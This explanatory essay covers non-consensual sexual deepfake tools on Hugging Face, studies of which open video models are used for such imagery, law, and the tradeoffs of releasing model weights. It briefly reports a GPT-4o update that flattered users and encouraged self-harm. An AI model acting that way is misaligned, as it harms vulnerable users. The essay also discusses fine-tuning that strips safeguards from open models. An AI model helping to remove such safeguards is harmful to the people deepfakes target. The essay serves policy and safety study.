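Hugging Face also lets people run models in a web browser, on pages called Spaces. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026) describes three tests of Spaces that the European nonprofit AI Forensics ran in the summer of 2026. In the first, the researchers collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task and had a language model inspect the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% of these showed any sign of checking their output, and none checked what users typed or uploaded.

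The researchers then took the nine image-editing tools that ranked highest in Hugging Face's default listing and gave each one a plain instruction to undress a woman in a picture. They used an AI-generated picture to avoid harming anyone. Seven of the nine tools did so. The sample was small, but these were prominent general-purpose tools, and the researchers used no trick prompts.

For the third test, they set up image-editing Spaces that recorded requests and returned only an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 distinct requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the picture, and women were the targets of 95% of those requests. Minors were the subject of 6.7% of the sexual requests. Only 3.6% of all requests involved a recognizable public figure, whereas the deepfake videos of 2019 mostly showed entertainers.

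Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound for such tools, because they had not advertised theirs as sexual. It could also be too high, because people whose requests other services refuse have a particular reason to try an unfamiliar tool, and someone who received an error might reword the request and be counted twice. The researchers also could not tell how many of the pictures showed real people. The result is good evidence that many people try to use ordinary image editors this way, but the share may differ on other Spaces.

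The deepfake developers' main objection to filters was that users could alter the code to remove them. This does not apply to Spaces, which run on servers where users cannot alter the code and Hugging Face can block a request or take a tool offline. Paul Bouchaud told WIRED that the company could "easily" filter what goes in and out, but Hugging Face said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. It acknowledged a "gap" in the safeguards that some developers had adopted and said it was working on the problem. The company's reply appears in a letter from Senator Margaret Hassan to its chief executive, which cites WIRED's reporting and was published by the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress.

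That may be true of a site with 1.5 million Spaces, many of which run their developers' own code. But Hugging Face could test the popular image editors and suspend those that fail, without inspecting every request. In an August update on the web page for *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics says it built a prototype that automates such testing and used it to find Spaces that could make non-consensual imagery. Bouchaud and Faddoul explain in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (2026) that detecting nudity is not enough, because people also make sexual images consensually. The test must also check whether the output still shows the person in the original picture. Even then, it can identify a tool capable of abuse but cannot tell whether a particular person consented, so the platform would have to decide whether to block some consensual uses as well.

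Some of the material would be easier to deal with because deleting it requires no new technology. For example, Bouchaud and Semenzin found pages on Hugging Face that compared undressing services by price and by how well they preserved a person's face. Some pages promoting such services disappeared after WIRED contacted the company, although WIRED could not establish whether its questions were the reason.

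Governments have started to pressure the platform directly. Loupia's *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the findings to the European Commission, the police reporting service Pharos and the media regulator Arcom. Digital Watch's *Australia moves to curb nudify tools after eSafety action* reports that Hugging Face changed its terms to require uploaders to reduce the risk of misuse in Australia, where the online safety regulator eSafety can seek large fines. Such terms have little effect by themselves if, as in the AI Forensics sample, hardly any developers add safeguards and the platform lets their tools stay online.

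### What the law covers

As of December 2026, US, UK and EU law covers people who share non-consensual sexual imagery more clearly than those who make or host the tools for creating it. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* notes that sharing such imagery is illegal in the US and the UK. Sites that carry the images also have duties to remove them. Fanvue's *New Policy* (2026), a notice from a content platform, cites the US TAKE IT DOWN Act and the UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 as the reasons for its removal procedure. A duty to remove an image does not oblige anyone to remove a model that could make it, though the San Francisco lawsuit over undressing websites shows that US authorities can sometimes pursue toolmakers under general business law. The UK planned to ban "nudify" apps by the end of 2026, according to WIRED. A 2024 directive requires EU countries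 to criminalize making and then publishing sexually explicit deepfakes, and an amendment to the EU's AI Act would go further. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, the amendment prohibits AI systems that are designed to make non-consensual intimate imagery or lack reasonable safeguards against it. The European Parliament approved it in June 2026 and it was due to apply from 2 December, but in July it still needed formal adoption by the Council of the EU. It is aimed at developers and users, and its effect on hosts is less certain. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, points out that the tools need not be apps. A Space that undresses people on Hugging Face's servers looks much like the systems the amendment describes, but it is less clear whether the ban would cover a downloadable model that can do the same after someone modifies it.

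## What the case means for releasing model weights

### Openness and the two kinds of harm

Widder and colleagues distinguish implementation harm from use-based harm, and conclude that openness helps developers hold one another to account but not their users. Developers can see every change to public code, and outsiders can find its faults and trace them to whoever wrote the lines. One participant described a closed face-swapping app in which somebody had hidden a cryptocurrency miner. Contributors to an open project would have had a good chance of spotting it. But public code also saves a person who wants to make abusive videos the work of writing the software, and its developers can see almost nothing of what people do with it.

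Both effects appear in the history of LAION-5B, a public collection of links to captioned images that Stability AI used to train Stable Diffusion. LAION released it in March 2022. Because the collection was public, an outside researcher was able to discover that it included child sexual abuse material, and reported this in December 2023. LAION released a cleaned version in August 2024. Kamachee and colleagues point out that developers had by then trained many models on the original, and that people still use some of them.

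A company that releases only weights gives outsiders less to inspect, and they can't read weights the way they read code. DeepSeek published R1's weights and training methods but not its training data, as Smith, Patel and colleagues (2026) note in *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI*. Such a release lets use-based harm spread as easily as a fully open one would, but with less of the transparency that helps people correct implementation harm.

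### What a developer can foresee

Advice on AI ethics often assumes that developers can control how people use their software, or at least know or can imagine the uses. Widder and colleagues call this the downstream control assumption. They cite a guide to TensorFlow, Google's free machine learning library, which tells developers to start by asking whom they are building for. The assumption held for the military contract that Google gave up. The company could refuse the customer and, because it knew the intended use, could test how often its software mislabelled images in that setting. The developers of the deepfake project could not control who used their software or what they used it for.

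A company that publishes weights loses control in much the same way. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI models. After outsiders found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, whose weights people download from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. A developer can stop distributing an open-weight model, but anyone who has a copy can keep using and sharing it, and the developer can't see what they do.

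Before release, though, a model company is in a much stronger position than the deepfake project, which began with code that was already public. Only a few well-funded organisations can train a large model from scratch, and nobody else has a copy until they publish it. They choose the training data, and they can test the model and give a small group early access. They may not know their users, but by 2025 the makers of video generators could predict from three years of experience with image generators that some people would make sexual videos of real women. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends that developers plan for the many variants others may make, instead of assessing one finished product.

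### Which video models people use for sexual content

Kamachee and colleagues chose ten video model families, taking general-purpose generators released since 2024 that people had downloaded from Hugging Face more than 10,000 times in the previous month. They looked at over 50 websites, apps and chat groups, but most did not show how many results a search returned, so they counted results for each model's name on Civitai, on a site that archives Civitai's models, and in six Reddit forums, three general and three sexual. To separate sexual models from others on Civitai, they searched with the adult filter off and then on, and took the difference.

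Two models, Alibaba's Wan 2.x and Stability AI's Stable Video Diffusion, accounted for about 86% of the results in the sexual Reddit forums and 40% of those in the general forums. Wan alone accounted for 62% of the sexual search results for models on Civitai and the archive, compared with 41% of the other results. Among videos on Civitai, it accounted for 94% of the sexual results but also 91% of the rest, so its share there mostly reflects its general popularity.

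Wan was the only model that accounted for a larger share of sexual material than of other material on all three measures. The researchers also call Stable Video Diffusion, HunyuanVideo and LTX-Video disproportionately sexual, but each of them accounted for a larger share of sexual material on only one measure. The evidence that people favour Wan for sexual content is therefore much stronger than the evidence about the other three.

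Search results are a rough guide to how much a model is used, since a post can mention a model without showing anything made with it, and some of the search terms, such as "cosmos" and "mochi", are also ordinary words. For legal and ethical reasons, the researchers did not look for non-consensual imagery. They assumed that a model's use for sexual content in general roughly tracks its use for abuse, which is plausible but untested.

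The developers published little that would explain the pattern. Alibaba wrote one sentence about it in its technical report, stating that it had scored all of Wan's training data for sexual content and filtered it. It did not answer the researchers' questions about how. Of the ten developers they contacted, only CogVideoX's replied, and briefly. Only the Cosmos report described tests for sexual content, and no developer reported testing a version of its model that had been fine-tuned to produce such content. Wan's popularity suggests that Alibaba's filter was a weak safeguard, but without more detail nobody outside the company can tell whether the filter missed a lot of material or users trained the ability back in.

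### Three versions of Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion gives better evidence about filtering, because Stability AI changed its training data between versions. The company trained version 1, released between August and October 2022, on largely unfiltered web images, including pornography. For version 2.0, released that November, it filtered out adult content. Users complained, and one wrote on Reddit that people had abandoned the model because it couldn't make sexual images. The technical report for SDXL, released in July 2023, gives no details about sexual images in the training data, and Kamachee and colleagues infer that the company included them again.

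They searched Civitai for three sexual terms under each version's tag and counted the models fine-tuned from each version. The last column of the table is derived from the ratio of sexual to other models, which they also report.

| Version | Results for three sexual search terms | Fine-tuned models tagged as sexual | Other fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | at least 179,345 | 37,075 | about 76,000 |
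| 2.x (filtered) | 128 | 186 | about 930 |
| SDXL | over 300,000 | 19,015 | about 28,000 |

The fall from at least 179,345 results to 128 is weaker evidence for filtering than it looks, because people made little of any kind with version 2. The number of sexual models fell by 99.5% from version 1, and the number of other models fell by almost 99%. If the ratio of sexual to other models had stayed the same, there would have been about 456 sexual models alongside the 930 others. There were 186, about 60% fewer.

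That 60% may underestimate the effect of filtering, because some people probably abandoned version 2 when they found that it couldn't make sexual images. It could also be an overestimate. Version 2 was worse at imitating celebrities and artists, and Stability AI made other changes to the model, any of which might have driven away people who made sexual content. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that architecture and community preferences may have contributed.

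The comparison also can't show that less abuse took place overall, because people who disliked the filtered model could keep using version 1. It does show that few of them retrained version 2, although they could have. It also shows why a company might hesitate to filter. Users left the filtered model, and the next major version was again popular for sexual content.

### Whether restraint is pointless once other models are out

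The deepfake developers thought their restraint would achieve little because other tools existed, and a model company could argue the same today. Kamachee and colleagues call this the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. They reply that many people who make non-consensual sexual images are teenagers with little technical skill, who may give up if the easiest tools block their requests or produce poor results. They compare this with online piracy, where one review found that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%, even though determined users could still find the material. They add that the first widely available tools shape what later developers build on and what users expect.

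The piracy figures support the general point that small obstacles change behaviour, but we can't use them to estimate how much a safeguard would reduce deepfake abuse. Someone who can't find a pirated copy of a film can buy it legally, while someone who wants a fake nude of a classmate has no legal substitute and might drop the idea or look harder for a tool.

More recently, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) studied how people use the available tools. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, they collected 41 days of posts from a board on the anonymous forum 4chan where people ask others to make sexual images of someone in a photograph. Using automated classifiers, they identified 24,105 items of AI-generated sexual imagery, about a third of them videos. Non-celebrities appeared in 55.8% of the items and were the targets of about three-quarters of the requests.

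The researchers describe a shift away from deepfakes of celebrities. This partly reflects where they looked, because MrDeepFakes, the best-known site in earlier research, allowed only celebrities. Their celebrity classifier was also right for only 88 of 100 test images. But tools that need only one photograph have made private people much easier to target.

A commercial detector attributed 66.5% of the videos to Wan and 7.3% to HunyuanVideo. If Alibaba had kept Wan closed, some people would surely have used HunyuanVideo instead. But the strong preference for Wan suggests that it was better or easier to use, so without it people would probably have made fewer or less convincing videos. An older image generator would not have fully replaced Wan, which is the main weakness in the argument that withholding a model's weights is pointless once earlier models have been released.

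Some of the findings favour the deepfake developers' view. Cui and colleagues found links on the forum to 1,451 models whose publishers described them as sexual, nearly all on one archive. Platforms had deleted 63% of these at least once, but people could still download them. Production also depended heavily on a few skilled people. 61 named accounts posted about a fifth of all items, and one posted 780. A safeguard that stops beginners would not stop these people from making images for others. But they answered a minority of requests, about 23% by the researchers' estimate, which is probably low because the software could miss matching faces. Someone who can't make an image alone therefore often doesn't get one.

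### The case for releasing weights

The marginal risk of an open release is the risk it adds to what closed models and existing tools already make possible. Smith and colleagues argue for judging openness by this measure, because widely available closed models also enable large-scale misuse.

Grok, a closed model from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the clearest example. From late December 2025, people used its image editor to make sexualized pictures of others without their consent. They didn't have to download a model or learn to run one. Kamachee and colleagues cite a peak of 7,751 images an hour. Cui and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 million in 11 days, including 23,000 of children. That would average more than 11,000 an hour, so the two figures can't both be right if they count the same thing, but either would mean abuse on a very large scale.

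So closed weights do little good if the company doesn't use the control they give it. But the company keeps that control and can change the service for everyone at once. Kamachee and colleagues cite an NBC News report that Musk's social network X limited some of the images after a backlash, though Grok would still make them. Members of the forum that Cui and colleagues studied were also using mainly open models in the weeks after Grok's peak. Open release therefore probably adds to the risk of non-consensual imagery, though nobody has measured by how much.

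But open weights also let researchers study a model without its owner's permission. Casper and colleagues mention that the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model close to the frontier. Open models also make people less dependent on a few companies that could raise prices, withdraw a service or decide what users may ask. Smith and colleagues caution that openness does not automatically spread power, because training and running large models still takes computing resources few organisations have. A large company can also benefit when outsiders improve its open model for free. The benefits of openness are hard to weigh against abuse because some people benefit while others are harmed. Kamachee and colleagues don't propose banning open models and think developers could greatly reduce the abuse without closing them.

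### Safeguards that survive modification

A user can delete a separate filter that comes with a model, so a lasting safeguard has to be part of the weights. Researchers call a model tamper-resistant if it is hard to restore an ability that the developer has removed. They usually measure this by counting the fine-tuning steps needed to restore the ability. Each step adjusts the weights slightly in response to some examples.

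Casper and colleagues report that developers of these defences often claim resistance to thousands of training examples, but that the best current ones withstand only several hundred training steps when other researchers attack them. Even a defence that withstood thousands of steps might take an attacker only minutes and tens of dollars to overcome. Gathering suitable examples could be a bigger obstacle, although probably not for pornography, which is plentiful online.

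Filtering the training data seemed more promising, because it keeps a model from learning the material at all. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which filtering text about biological hazards out of a language model's training data made the model over ten times more resistant to learning that material later than other methods did. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) has since cast doubt on whether filtering itself produced that resistance. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write that filtering may work better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop weapons, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. Making a nude image is probably closer to the simple kind.

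Companies could at least test how their models might be modified for harm before releasing the weights. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded open-weight models, mostly language models, and six image and video models that people use for deepfakes. Only OpenAI, for gpt-oss, reported fine-tuning its model for harmful purposes before release to see what an attacker could achieve. No developer reported releasing a model in stages for safety reasons. Some may have done more than they reported, but outsiders cannot check.

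### Disagreements about responsibility

If developers can foresee and reduce misuse, the question is whether anyone should require them to do so. Smith and colleagues, including Widder, describe a workshop on openness in AI for which 75 people from universities, companies, governments and non-profits registered. The participants largely agreed on the future they wanted, but their proposals for reaching it conflicted. One proposal was a "safe harbor for open developers", and another was a liability regime covering "foreseeable harms". One group wrote both that openness should be compulsory and that systems should be closed when necessary to protect marginalized communities.

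Smith and colleagues describe four tensions behind such proposals. Workshop participants disagreed over whether openness is good in itself or only as a means to something else, whether to release more models or help more people use them, whether openness should be mandatory or conditional, and whether it is enough without good governance. Most participants lived in the United States and more than half worked at universities, so the workshop can't show how common each view is.

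The demand for liability is easier to defend against model companies than against volunteers. A company that has trained a video generator can afford to test whether it makes sexual images of real people. Kamachee and colleagues accept that some precautions, such as staged release, may burden small developers and academics more than large companies. They also describe an April 2025 Arkansas law that lets the state's attorney general sue the developer of an image generator used to make a deepfake, if the developer had no "reasonable safeguards". Such a rule penalizes developers who fail to prepare for likely misuse, without requiring them to control every user. Its effect would depend largely on what courts consider reasonable when anyone can fine-tune the model afterwards.

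### How far the lesson carries over to other harms

A video generator that can't make sexual content is still useful for most purposes, though some adults would lose a legitimate use. Cyberattacks are harder to prevent by removing abilities from a model. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities that are closely tied to useful ones, such as offensive and defensive hacking. A company that tried to remove everything an attacker might use could also make its model worse at programming, which is one of the main things customers want.

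The people at risk also have different defences. The owner of a computer system can repair a flaw before anyone exploits it, and may use the same open model to find it. A woman whose photographs are online has no comparable way to stop someone from making a fake of her. A capable open model might therefore help defenders in computer security, but it would bring almost no benefit to the targets of sexual deepfakes.

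Partial safeguards help more against some harms than others. A measure that stops half the people who would make abusive deepfakes does a great deal of good. With biological weapons, a single capable group might cause a catastrophe, so a measure that stops 95% of those who try could still leave most of the danger in place. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that some models might enable acute misuse if released openly, even with safeguards. The deepfakes evidence can't show which models those would be.

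Developers of video models could learn from years of abuse involving image generators. There may be no such record for a new ability to attack computers or work with dangerous biology. But closed models usually gain a new ability first, and Bengio and colleagues estimated in November 2025 that open-weight models were less than a year behind. If the companies that run closed models published reports of the misuse they saw, the developers of open ones would have some warning before they released weights they could not take back.
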